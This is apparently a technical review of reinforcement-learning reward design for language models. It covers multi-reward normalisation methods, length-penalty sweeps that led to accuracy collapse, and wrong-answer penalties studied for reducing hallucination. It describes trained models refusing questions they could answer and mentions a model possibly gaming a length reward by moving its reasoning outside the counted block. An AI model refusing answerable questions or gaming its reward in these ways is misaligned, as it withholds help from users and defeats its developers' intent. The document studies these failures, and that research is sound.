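Liu and colleagues proposed GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization) to stop GRPO from merging distinct combinations of rewards. GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then normalises the total. GDPO changes the order:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them.
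3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch and divide by their standard deviation.

Their example has two outputs and two pass-or-fail rewards with equal weights. When one output fails both tests, GRPO gives the two outputs advantages of ±0.71, whether the better output passes one test or both. After the first two steps of GDPO, the advantages are ±0.71 if the better output passes one test and ±1.41 if it passes both.

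A second example in the paper does not work as described. Three outputs each have a total reward of 1, two for passing the first test and one for passing the second. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives them non-zero advantages where GRPO gives zeros. This is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights.

GDPO restores the weight in the group of eight. If the rule violation is a separate reward term, the rule-breaking answer's violation advantage is −2.65w after the second step and a clean answer's is +0.38w. The gap is 3.02w whether all eight answers are correct or only four. Before the batch step, a length reward with a weight of 0.01 likewise contributes a hundredth as much as one with a weight of 1 in an all-wrong group.

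The batch step can cancel the weight again. If nearly every group contains only correct outputs, only the penalty distinguishes outputs in the batch. Every sum is then proportional to w, and dividing by the batch's standard deviation removes w.

Rare answers also remain a problem if +1 and −w are two values of a single reward. Treating correct and wrong answers as separate reward terms would give a lone wrong answer −w · √(G − 1) after the second step and would, in theory, restore the intended threshold.

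Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and GDPO on mathematics by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both methods, the length reward approached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered more fully under GDPO than under GRPO, where it began to decline after about 400 steps and the longest responses grew sharply. Final accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 23.1% with GRPO and 29.4% with GDPO, compared with 29.8% before training.

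The decline fits their view that GRPO loses useful distinctions, but GDPO changes several parts of the calculation at once, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. They report no repeat runs for the mathematics experiment. Their tool-calling results, which average five runs, show a smaller advantage for GDPO, with 32.8% accuracy against 30.2% for GRPO.

They also varied the length weight on a seven-billion-parameter model, with the correctness weight fixed at 1. The table gives the share of AIME responses longer than 4,000 tokens, which was 85.6% before training. In the last two columns, only correct answers could earn the length reward.

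| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, correct answers only | GDPO, correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, quartering the weight made little difference under GRPO and only slightly more under GDPO, so cancellation cannot be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model meets the length limit at any of these weights because the limit is much easier to satisfy than correctness. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect than any change in the weight. It also made the weight matter more, although under GDPO nearly all of the change came between weights of 1.0 and 0.75.

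Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) apply GDPO to image captioning in *BalCapRL*, where the rewards are continuous scores. They prove that under GRPO, with the other outputs held fixed, an output's advantage depends only on the total of its scores. They consider this a loss of information, but it may be what the developer wanted. A developer who sets weights to specify how much of one score to trade for another presumably wants outputs with equal totals to be treated equally.

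Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that if the weights are meant to apply to the raw rewards, the weighted rewards should be added before they are normalised. GDPO normalises each reward first, which in effect multiplies it by its weight divided by its standard deviation on the prompt. This changes little for pass-or-fail rewards in small groups but matters more for continuous rewards. In their tool-calling task, the length score of outputs that passed the accuracy check varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76, and GDPO stretches such small differences to the same spread as any other reward.

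### Other changes to the calculation

The simplest fix is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation. The rule-breaking answer in the group of eight then scores exactly w less than a clean answer, whatever the rest of the group contains. This also preserves the intended threshold for abstaining.

When Liu and colleagues tried this version, which skips the division, on tool calling, the share of correctly formatted outputs averaged 0% over five runs, against 76% for ordinary GRPO. Accuracy was similar. They attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that their correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and their format reward only from 0 to 1. When outputs tie on correctness, ordinary GRPO scales up the differences in format reward, but without the division those differences have only a small effect on training. A developer who skips the division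 therefore has to set the relative scales of the rewards by hand.

Olaleye and colleagues address correlated rewards. If outputs that pass a format check also tend to be correct, adding the two rewards counts their shared variation twice. Their method, WAS-PO, estimates the correlations during training and removes them from the normalised rewards (whitening) before applying the weights.

Whitening can reverse the sign of a weight. If two rewards have weights a and b, where a is larger, the second reward's weight becomes negative when the correlation between the rewards exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, this threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the weights applied to the normalised rewards are 2.94 and −2.01. In a mathematics experiment with weights of 1 and 0.3, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training with whitening while accuracy rose, whereas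 both rose under GDPO.

WAS-PO's other results were mixed. It earned 3.8% more training reward than GDPO with three rewards and 3.9% more with four, but slightly less with two. Its accuracy on held-out prompts was no better than GDPO's with three rewards and about three percentage points worse with four. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend the method for improving held-out accuracy. WAS-PO also normalises over the batch, whereas GDPO normalises over the group, and they separated the effects of the two changes only in the two-reward case.

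Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, try to stop a secondary reward from overruling the main one. Suppose a wrong but short answer has a correctness advantage of −0.5 and a length advantage of +1.5. With a length weight of 0.5, the sum is +0.25, so training reinforces a wrong answer. Their method, PAPO, adds the two advantages only if they have the same sign. Otherwise it multiplies the main advantage by

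1 − tanh(w · |secondary advantage| / |main advantage|),

which is always positive. The short wrong answer gets −0.05. PAPO then normalises within the group again. This can change an individual advantage's sign, but an output with a positive main advantage always stays above one with a negative main advantage.

That guarantee does not cover groups in which every answer is correct or every answer is wrong. In those groups the main advantages are all zero, so only w times the secondary advantage remains, and the final normalisation cancels w, as in GRPO. The table shows the gap between a clean correct answer and the rule-breaker in the groups of eight at w = 0.1. It omits WAS-PO because that method's result depends on correlations across the whole batch.

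| Method | All eight correct | Four correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.02 | 0.20 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GDPO, before the batch step | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| PAPO | 3.02 | 0.31 |

In PAPO's own tests, an eight-billion-parameter model nevertheless averaged 59.9% accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks with PAPO, compared with 51.0% with GRPO and 50.9% with GDPO. The model also stayed within the length limit most often with PAPO. The largest gain over GRPO was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 percentage points.

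## Experiments on length penalties

Group normalisation can give a tiny length weight nearly as much influence as a large one, so a useful sweep includes zero and some very small weights. Lee and colleagues published such a sweep in June 2026, using the reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B.

### A sweep that looked flat at step 400

The model was trained with GRPO on about 15,000 mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with a group size of 16. It was tested every 200 steps on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A correct answer received a reward of 1 plus a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, which shrank as the reasoning approached the limit of 8,192 tokens. A wrong answer received 0 minus a penalty of up to w, depending on its length. Correct formatting added 1 whether the answer was right or wrong. The runs below differ only in w, except that the two at w = 0 have different seeds. Each cell gives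 accuracy and the mean number of tokens, including the final response.

| Step | w = 0, first run | w = 0, second run | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86.2% / 5,142 | 87.8% / 4,753 | 89.2% / 4,666 | 88.0% / 4,793 | 88.2% / 5,111 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
| 600 | 88.0% / 3,937 | 80.6% / 1,634 | 76.0% / 1,598 | 83.8% / 1,823 | 87.6% / 2,912 |
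| 800 | 87.0% / 2,977 | 67.8% / 970 | 65.4% / 1,005 | 62.8% / 832 | 82.8% / 1,812 |
| 1,000 | 87.8% / 2,571 | 55.8% / 984 | 62.4% / 881 | 56.0% / 594 | 67.8% / 1,392 |
| 1,200 | 84.4% / 2,255 | 59.6% / 591 | 65.8% / 901 | 61.8% / 991 | 66.2% / 1,453 |

Before training, the model scored 88.8% with 5,553 tokens. At step 400, every run was between 86.8% and 88.6%, and responses were 16% to 50% shorter. A sweep that ended there would have shown shorter answers with almost no loss of accuracy at every weight. By step 1,200, four of the five runs had fallen to between 59.6% and 66.2%. Each full run took about 48 GPU-hours, which gave an incentive to stop early.

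Length gave an earlier warning of collapse than accuracy did. At step 400, the run that did not collapse was still producing 4,678 tokens, while the others had dropped below 3,900. Lee and colleagues also found that in collapsing runs, more than half of the groups had identical rewards about 200 steps before accuracy fell, compared with under 35% in stable runs. If the reward for every answer includes a length term, rewards can be identical only when reasoning lengths are identical. So the model may have begun to skip its reasoning block and reason in the final response, which the length term did not count.

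The token counts in the table include the final response and never fall below 591, so they can't be used to confirm that any run met the 500-token condition in the paper's criterion for collapse. Even the "stable" run nearly met the accuracy condition, a lasting drop of at least 5% from the peak, because it finished 4.2 points below its peak. On harder tests, this run had clearly deteriorated. Its OlympiadBench score fell from 55.3% before training to 33.2%, close to the 30% to 33% of three collapsed runs with other rewards. Its score on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 fell from 30% to 10%. Whether this run counts as stable therefore depends on the benchmark.

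Other researchers have seen similar delays. In *Thinking Fast and Right*, Su and Cardie (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a fixed penalty per token. Accuracy held up for about 100 steps, then fell sharply along with length. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy "abruptly plummets" under length-aware rewards while responses shorten as intended.

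### Which answers the penalty charged

Lee and colleagues conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers leads to collapse. Their printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, but their explanation requires the opposite. The appendix repeats this formula in its list of exact rewards, yet the proof there depends on rewards falling as wrong answers get longer. The paper links to no code, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

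The order in which the runs collapsed fits the printed formula slightly better. Lee and colleagues mark the onset of collapse at step 600 for w = 0.01, step 800 for 0.05 and step 1,000 for 0.10, and attribute the timing to fluctuations early in training. A penalty on short wrong answers would slow the shortening, especially at higher weights, and responses were longer at higher non-zero weights at steps 400 and 600. With only one run at each non-zero weight, this could easily be chance. There were two runs at w = 0, one of which collapsed, and these are too few to establish a boundary at zero.

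The sweep was part of a comparison of eleven reward configurations, and the appendix gives formulas for nine. The table lists those outside the sweep, with their MATH-500 results at step 1,200. For the accuracy-only reward, Lee and colleagues report the result at step 1,000 instead. L is the token limit.

| Configuration | Correct answer earns | Wrong answer earns | Accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
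| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 88.8% / 4,091 |
| Uniform penalty | 1 − 0.3 · length/L | −0.3 · length/L | 68.0% / 561 |
| GRPO-LEAD | exp(−length/L) | −1 | 55.8% / 1,005 |
| ReCut | 1/length | −1/length | 65.6% / 943 |
| ACOER | 1 + an adaptive brevity bonus | 0 | 88.4% / 2,134 |

The uniform penalty is the best evidence for their conclusion. It penalises long wrong answers, and among correct answers it favours short ones exactly as strongly as the bonus in the sweep does. The other two failures support the conclusion less well because, as printed, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer the same reward and ReCut penalises short wrong answers most.

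Every collapsed configuration with a printed formula also rewards shorter correct answers, so this brevity bonus could have caused some of the collapses. It was the only length term in the second run at w = 0, and Lee and colleagues attribute that collapse to it.

They count collapse in eight of eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers, and in one of six others. That makes 14 cases, which is hard to reconcile with the eleven configurations listed. GRPO-LEAD's printed formula puts it in the second group, and moving it there would change the counts to seven of seven and two of seven.

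### Rewards that charge only correct answers

Three other studies varied a length term that affects only correct answers. All three trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, so their results are easier to compare.

In *ExpThink*, the software records the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem. A correct solution earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than the record, and a reduced reward otherwise. A wrong solution earns 0. The table shows the results of changing the reduced reward.

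| Reward for correct but long answers | AIME24 accuracy / tokens | MATH-500 accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% / 1,510 | 43.6% / 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% / 2,781 | 70.4% / 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% / 5,350 | 82.2% / 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% / 7,557 | 84.8% / 2,343 |
| Before training | 27.9% / 12,019 | 81.0% / 4,636 |

Accuracy rises steeply with the reward, with no sign of a jump between the tested values. On AIME24, it rose by 9.0, 11.9 and 7.0 points from one setting to the next. On MATH-500, most of the change came between 0 and 0.3, with no settings tested in between, so a sharper transition there remains possible. The effect is large enough to matter in practice, since lowering the reward from 0.5 to 0.3 takes the model from slightly better than its starting point on MATH-500 to more than ten points worse.

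The moving record probably contributes to the steepness, because each shorter success tightens the target, and a lucky guess can set a record too short for proper reasoning to match.

GR³ (Group Relative Reward Rescaling), the method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, was less sensitive. It multiplies the task reward by

1 / (1 + w · length / mean length in the group).

Wrong answers earn zero whatever their length, so in mathematics this also penalizes length only in correct answers. As w fell from 1.0 to 0.33, AIME24 accuracy rose from 34.9% to 45.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 83.0% to 89.3%. Lowering w further to 0.10 reduced AIME24 accuracy by 2.0 points and MATH-500 accuracy by 1.1, differences that could be noise, while MATH-500 responses grew from 2,214 to 3,419 tokens. Even at w = 1.0, the harshest setting, AIME24 accuracy was above the untrained model's 30.0% and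 MATH-500 accuracy was within a point of its 83.9%.

One reason may be that the penalty depends on an answer's length relative to the others in its group, so halving the length of every answer leaves each multiplier unchanged. In *ExpThink*, by contrast, a new record permanently raises the standard for that problem.

Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, used a "powered" length penalty, which is effectively a bonus for short correct answers. A correct answer earns 1 + w/√length and a wrong one earns 0. At w = 4, a 400-token solution gets a bonus of 0.2 and a 10,000-token solution gets 0.04, so the incentive to shorten is weakest for long solutions. They trained on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group but does not divide the difference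 by the standard deviation. Each MATH-500 result below is the average of three training runs.

| w | 1.5B model, accuracy / tokens | 7B model, accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.9% / 5,446 | 92.4% / 4,141 |
| 1 | 83.2% / 3,558 | 91.2% / 2,015 |
| 2 | 85.1% / 3,606 | 90.0% / 1,977 |
| 3 | 81.5% / 2,867 | 90.3% / 1,744 |
| 4 | 80.3% / 2,811 | 91.3% / 1,906 |
| 5 | 81.9% / 3,350 | 89.0% / 2,009 |
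| 8 | not tested | 88.5% / 1,362 |
| 10 | not tested | 78.9% / 816 |
| 20 | 77.5% / 2,620 | not tested |
| 30 | 74.6% / 2,569 | not tested |

For the smaller model, a thirtyfold increase in the weight lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, with the loss spread over the range. The larger model lost 2.7 points between w = 1 and w = 8, then 9.6 points between 8 and 10. Its AIME24 accuracy also fell by 8.4 points over the same last step. This is the closest any of the three studies comes to an abrupt switch, but because the figures are averages across runs, the drop could equally reflect a change in how often training fails. For example, two runs at 88.5% and one at 59.7% would also average 78.9%.

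Averaging did not remove all the noise. The smaller model's responses grew from 2,811 to 3,350 tokens as the weight rose from 4 to 5, although a larger reward for brevity should not lengthen them. Differences between neighbouring weights in the low range are therefore weak evidence of which is best. Ling and colleagues' main results for the smaller model nevertheless use w = 5 on GSM8K and AIME24 and w = 2 on MATH-500, so no single trained model achieved all the scores in that row of results.

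### Letting accuracy set the weight

If a fixed weight is safe early in training and harmful later, one remedy is to lower it when accuracy drops. ACOER, the method Lee and colleagues propose, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers. The bonus weight starts at 0.02, rises by 2% at each adjustment while accuracy holds, and falls by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points. It also measures length against a budget that tracks the recent average length of correct answers. After training, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 was almost unchanged, and it used 62% fewer tokens. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale, however, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. Lee and colleagues used default values for the settings that control the adjustments and did not test how much those values affect the results.

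Su and Cardie did run such a test on a similar controller. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer minus w per token, and after each step

new w = max(0, w + η · (accuracy − target)),

where η sets how quickly the weight responds. They started with w and η both at 0.001 and a target of 0.62, roughly the model's initial accuracy. Mean response length on the training problems fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000, and accuracy on the test sets dropped by less than four points.

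The starting weight is surprisingly large. Taken literally, it subtracts 5 points for a 5,000-token response when a correct answer adds only 1, which is beyond the solvability bound for any problem that needs more than 1,000 tokens. Accuracy probably held up at first because correct responses were about half as long as wrong ones, so the penalty initially favoured them too. The weight rose for about 50 steps and reached zero around step 100. Responses did not return to their former length in the remaining 320 steps. The final weight alone would therefore not explain why the model writes short answers.

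The results depended strongly on the target. With a target of 0.7, the weight fell to zero within ten steps and responses stayed relatively long. With a target of 0.5, the weight kept rising until about step 120, then fell too slowly, and the model collapsed into very short, poor answers. Su and Cardie estimated the working target of 0.62 from a single batch. If that batch supplied 64 independent results, the standard error was about 0.06, half the distance between 0.62 and 0.5.

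The response rate, η, also mattered. When accuracy is 0.1 below target, removing a weight of 0.001 takes one step at η = 0.01, ten steps at 0.001 and a hundred at 0.0001. The slowest of these settings also ended in collapse, while the fastest avoided it but made the weight swing sharply. Adaptation therefore replaces one sensitive number with two, the accuracy target and the response rate, although the target is easier to estimate before training than a per-token penalty.

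### When results disagree

Two of these studies tested a penalty devised by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette and got very different results. The penalty lowers the reward for a correct answer according to how many standard deviations its length is above or below the group's mean. Ling and colleagues tried weights from 0.05 to 0.4 and reported a sharp loss of accuracy at 0.4. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reported 87.2% on MATH-500 for GRPO without a length penalty, but 76.0% with a weight of only 0.01 and 60.5% with a weight of 0.2.

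Both comparisons used 1.5-billion-parameter models, but the GR³ researchers measured theirs after 800 training steps, while Ling and colleagues drew 32 prompts per iteration from 3,200 easy questions, which comes to 100 iterations if they used each question once. Training length is a plausible explanation for much of the gap, because models in other experiments collapsed late in training, but the training problems also differed.

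The damage in the GR³ comparison was also confined to easier problems. AIME24 accuracy stayed at about 41% with either weight, the same as without the penalty. This pattern is the opposite of what the solvability bound predicts for a uniform penalty per token. The GR³ paper attributes it to the division by the standard deviation of length. A model's answers to an easy problem tend to have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation and are penalized heavily.

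The effect of dividing the reward by its standard deviation also differed between studies. Ling and colleagues abandoned GRPO because, when every answer was correct, this division magnified the length term and responses shortened too fast. In *ExpThink*, the default method instead divides by the number of correct answers in the group. Restoring GRPO's usual division made responses 32% to 83% longer across the five benchmarks. It raised AIME24 accuracy from 28.8% to 35.4%, nearly as much as increasing the reduced reward from 0.5 to 0.7 did, but lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 82.2% to 77.4%. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because the two studies replaced the standard deviation with different things. However, they mean that a length weight that is safe for one algorithm may be wrong for another.

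Average length does not explain the differences in accuracy either. The harshest GR³ setting kept MATH-500 accuracy at 83.0% with an average of 848 tokens. Lee and colleagues' run at w = 0.10 started from a more accurate model but ended at 66.2% with an average of 1,453 tokens. Depending on how training shortened them, responses of the same length can contain condensed reasoning or reasoning that the model abandoned.

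A good weight for one task also may not suit another. The GR³ researchers used a short calibration phase to find the largest w at which a top-scoring answer of average length almost always stayed above its group's mean reward. They chose 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, which is about 250 times smaller. In chat, a reward model gives each response a continuous score. Good responses to the same prompt can score almost equally, so even a small length penalty can reverse their order.

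## Experiments on penalties for wrong answers

Developers penalize wrong answers to reduce hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, but the penalty can also teach the model to stop answering. The usual rule gives +1 for a correct answer, −w for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, for instance by writing "I don't know".

### When answering pays

The expected score of answering is q − w(1 − q), where q is the probability that the answer is right. Abstaining scores zero, so answering has the higher expected score when q exceeds w/(1 + w).

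| w | Threshold for answering | Expected score of an answer that is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 4.5 | 82% | −0.65 |
| 9 | 90% | −2.00 |

Raising w from 0 to 1 moves the threshold by 50 percentage points, while doubling w from 4.5 to 9 moves it by only 8. How much an ideal model would change its behaviour depends on how many questions have a q between the old and new thresholds.

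By the same calculation, a model that answers every question has an average score of zero when w equals its accuracy divided by its error rate. This break-even weight is 4 for a model that is right 80% of the time.

### How the penalty can produce refusal

The threshold assumes that the model judges each question separately. Che and colleagues argue that training can instead drive a model to refuse almost every question. This requires that answering every question would lose points on average, that abstaining is a discrete choice, and that all questions share one decision mechanism whose output has a limited range.

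Let p be the probability of answering a question, v the log odds of answering it, and v₀ the log odds before training. A small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so training pushes v in two ways:

- the reward contributes p(1 − p) · [q − w(1 − q)];
- the KL penalty contributes −β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀).

The reward gradient and the pull back towards the starting model both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Both therefore fade as refusal becomes nearly certain. Increasing β does not remove this factor.

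This would do little harm if each question had its own v. The two pushes would balance at v = v₀ + [q − w(1 − q)]/β, the best policy under a KL penalty, and the model would keep answering the questions it knew. But when questions share a mechanism, losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones.

For example, suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the other, easier 20%. With a penalty of w = 4.5 for each wrong answer, answering everything scores −2.36 on average, refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.145. A model that goes from answering everything to refusing everything therefore gains 94% of the reward it would gain by learning to answer only the easy questions. Its reward rises while its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls to zero. Che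 and colleagues prove that under their conditions the mean reward approaches zero from below roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so on a chart this looks like ordinary learning levelling off.

Their theory also allows the model to recover late in training. The few answers that it still samples may come increasingly from questions it knows. Once the average reward for those answers is positive, training starts to push the model back toward answering, but very weakly at first.

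Che and colleagues simulated a small decision rule on two equally common types of question, which the model would answer correctly 90% and 20% of the time. The rule received a noisy signal of the question's type. At a penalty weight of w = 4.5, it ended up answering no questions, however informative the signal, although the best rule would have answered 47% of them with the clearest signal. At w = 1, it learned the best rule. The break-even weight in this simulation is 1.22, between the two penalties. When Che and colleagues removed the limit on the mechanism's range, the rule also recovered at w = 4.5.

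### Refusal on questions the models could answer

Che and colleagues tested language models on short factual questions from two datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. In their training mixture, which was much like the example above, 80% of the questions were ones the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and the other 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, and the algorithm did not divide by the group's standard deviation.

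In all three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering on 500 held-out questions of the easier kind fell from 1.000 to below 0.008 within ten steps, and to no more than 0.00002 by step 8,000. When forced to respond, the model could still answer correctly 94% to 97% of the time.

To find what caused the refusals on easy questions, they repeated each run without the reward signal from the hard questions, keeping the KL penalty and the same random choices. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three repeats, so the losses on hard questions had caused the refusals. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero and the gradient of the KL penalty on the answer-or-refuse choice was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, as the theory predicts.

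A seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median returned to 1.0 between steps 6,310 and 7,943, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. With only one run at this size, the difference from the smaller model could be due to scale or to chance.

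These experiments show that the penalty can cause lasting refusal, but not how the outcome depends on w, because the full-model runs used only one penalty. A model that collapses within ten steps also has little time to learn which questions it can answer, so a lower learning rate might have changed the result.

### Sweeps of the abstention reward and the penalty

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, fixed the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for abstaining, a. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when q exceeds (1 + a)/2, the same threshold as w = (1 + a)/(1 − a) under the usual rule. They trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

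| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent w | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.60 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, which gives a break-even weight of 0.88. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the equivalent weight rose past that value, from 0.6 to 1. Qwen started at 67.5%, so its break-even weight was 2.08, higher than any weight in the sweep. Its abstention rate rose more gradually.

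Granite refused every question at the highest setting, which is probably more than the rule requires. With a = 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got about 71% of those right. Such answers score 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining. However, the test set had only about 100 questions, so this estimate is based on roughly 21 answers.

The starting model could matter more than the reward. Jha and colleagues first gave some Granite models supervised training in abstaining, either on randomly chosen questions or on those the model had got wrong. With a = 0 on MedMCQA, the abstention rate was 78% without this training, 73% after the random version and 7% after the targeted one. The 7% figure is puzzling because they report that the targeted training left the model abstaining around 60% of the time.

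On MATH, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, the preparation had the opposite effect. With a = −0.25, the unprepared model never abstained, while the model with targeted preparation abstained on 81% of problems. The unprepared model had abstained on only 0.03% of problems before reinforcement learning, so there were almost no abstentions to reward during training. A developer who varied the abstention reward on that model alone could have concluded that it was insensitive to the reward, when it had produced too few abstentions to learn from.

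Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty itself over a much wider range. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth, with the penalty w set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. They turned the KL penalty off and did not divide by the group's standard deviation. At w = 0, the model answered nearly everything and was wrong about 15% of the time. At w = 1, it answered 77.5% correctly and abstained on 19.5%.

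At w = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% around step 80 and then fell to 10% by step 300, while the model kept abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. If the sweep had ended at step 80, this run would have looked like a collapse. At w = 20, the main text reports that the model abstained on every puzzle after 312 steps, but a caption in the appendix gives correct-answer rates of 40% to 70% across all the penalties. The evidence for a switch to complete abstention between w = 10 and w = 20 is therefore uncertain. Even if the w = 20 run did collapse, it might have recovered with more training.

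Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH.

| w | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the reduction in errors came between w = 0 and w = 1, where the share of correct answers fell by less than one percentage point. From w = 5 to w = 10, correct answers fell by 19 points and wrong answers by 2.5 points. This change still increases the total reward at w = 10, because the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the reward for a correct one.

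These results can be used for the consistency test described earlier, in which the model trained with a given weight should score highest under that weight. Three of the five models pass. The other two score 0.004 and 0.010 below a model trained with a neighbouring weight, and these gaps could easily be noise. A model that had collapsed into refusing everything would have failed clearly, because it would score 0 at w = 10, where the models trained at w = 5 and w = 10 score 0.282 and 0.392. But Mohamadi and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward from each run's first 150 steps, which would hide any later collapse.

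### Why the outcomes differ

Two further studies trained with w = 1 without runaway refusal. *TruthRL* (2025) compared the three-valued rule with a reward that treats abstentions and wrong answers alike. That reward quickly drove abstention to nearly zero, while the three-valued rule preserved it. Under the three-valued rule, abstention became more common over training in groups with no correct answer and less common in groups with at least one. The rule is meant to produce this question-by-question behaviour, which would not occur if a shared mechanism pushed abstention in the same direction on every question.

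Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also kept w = 1 but added s(1 − 2q̂) to the advantage of each abstention, where q̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This encourages abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones. With s set to 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions with time-sensitive answers, was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55%. They conclude that a small adjustment destabilises training. But each setting was run only once, and accuracy was normal at 0 and 0.5, so the dip at 0.3 could also be a single bad run.

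Che and colleagues give two reasons why these studies avoided collapse. Group normalisation can impose an effective penalty of one, which equals the intended penalty when w = 1. The training data may also have been easy enough that answering every question did not lower the score, although they report no measurement of this. They add that short runs may not reveal a collapse because the reward rises during the collapse. The main *TIAR* comparison used only 20 training steps.

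The break-even weight can be calculated for the other experiments. The table gives the model's accuracy when it answers every question. For Jha and colleagues, this is the accuracy before training, and for Mohamadi and colleagues, it comes from the runs at w = 0. The figure for Che and colleagues is the average over their training mixture after they corrected for grading errors.

| Experiment | Accuracy | Break-even w | Abstention below break-even | Abstention above break-even |
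|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Granite | 47% | 0.88 | 0–7% | 78% at w = 1, 100% at w = 1.86 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen | 67.5% | 2.1 | 0–41% | not tested |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, puzzles | 84% | 5.3 | 19.5% at w = 1 | about 33% at w = 10, possibly 100% at w = 20 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, MATH | 88% | 7.7 | 0–13% | 34% at w = 10 |
| Che and colleagues, 1.5B | 46% | 0.85 | not tested | over 99% on known questions at w = 4.5 |

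Every case of near-total refusal occurred above the break-even weight. This fits the first condition in the theory, but an ideal model would also abstain more as the threshold passed its accuracy on typical questions. Refusing questions that a model can reliably answer is better evidence of a training failure, and even the puzzle model that recovered at w = 10 sometimes did this. Mohamadi and colleagues list three puzzles that the model trained without a penalty solved at least 98% of the time. The model trained at w = 10 abstained on them in 69% to 78% of attempts, although 98% is above the 91% threshold at that weight. Mohamadi and colleagues chose these puzzles as extreme examples, so it is unclear how common the problem was.

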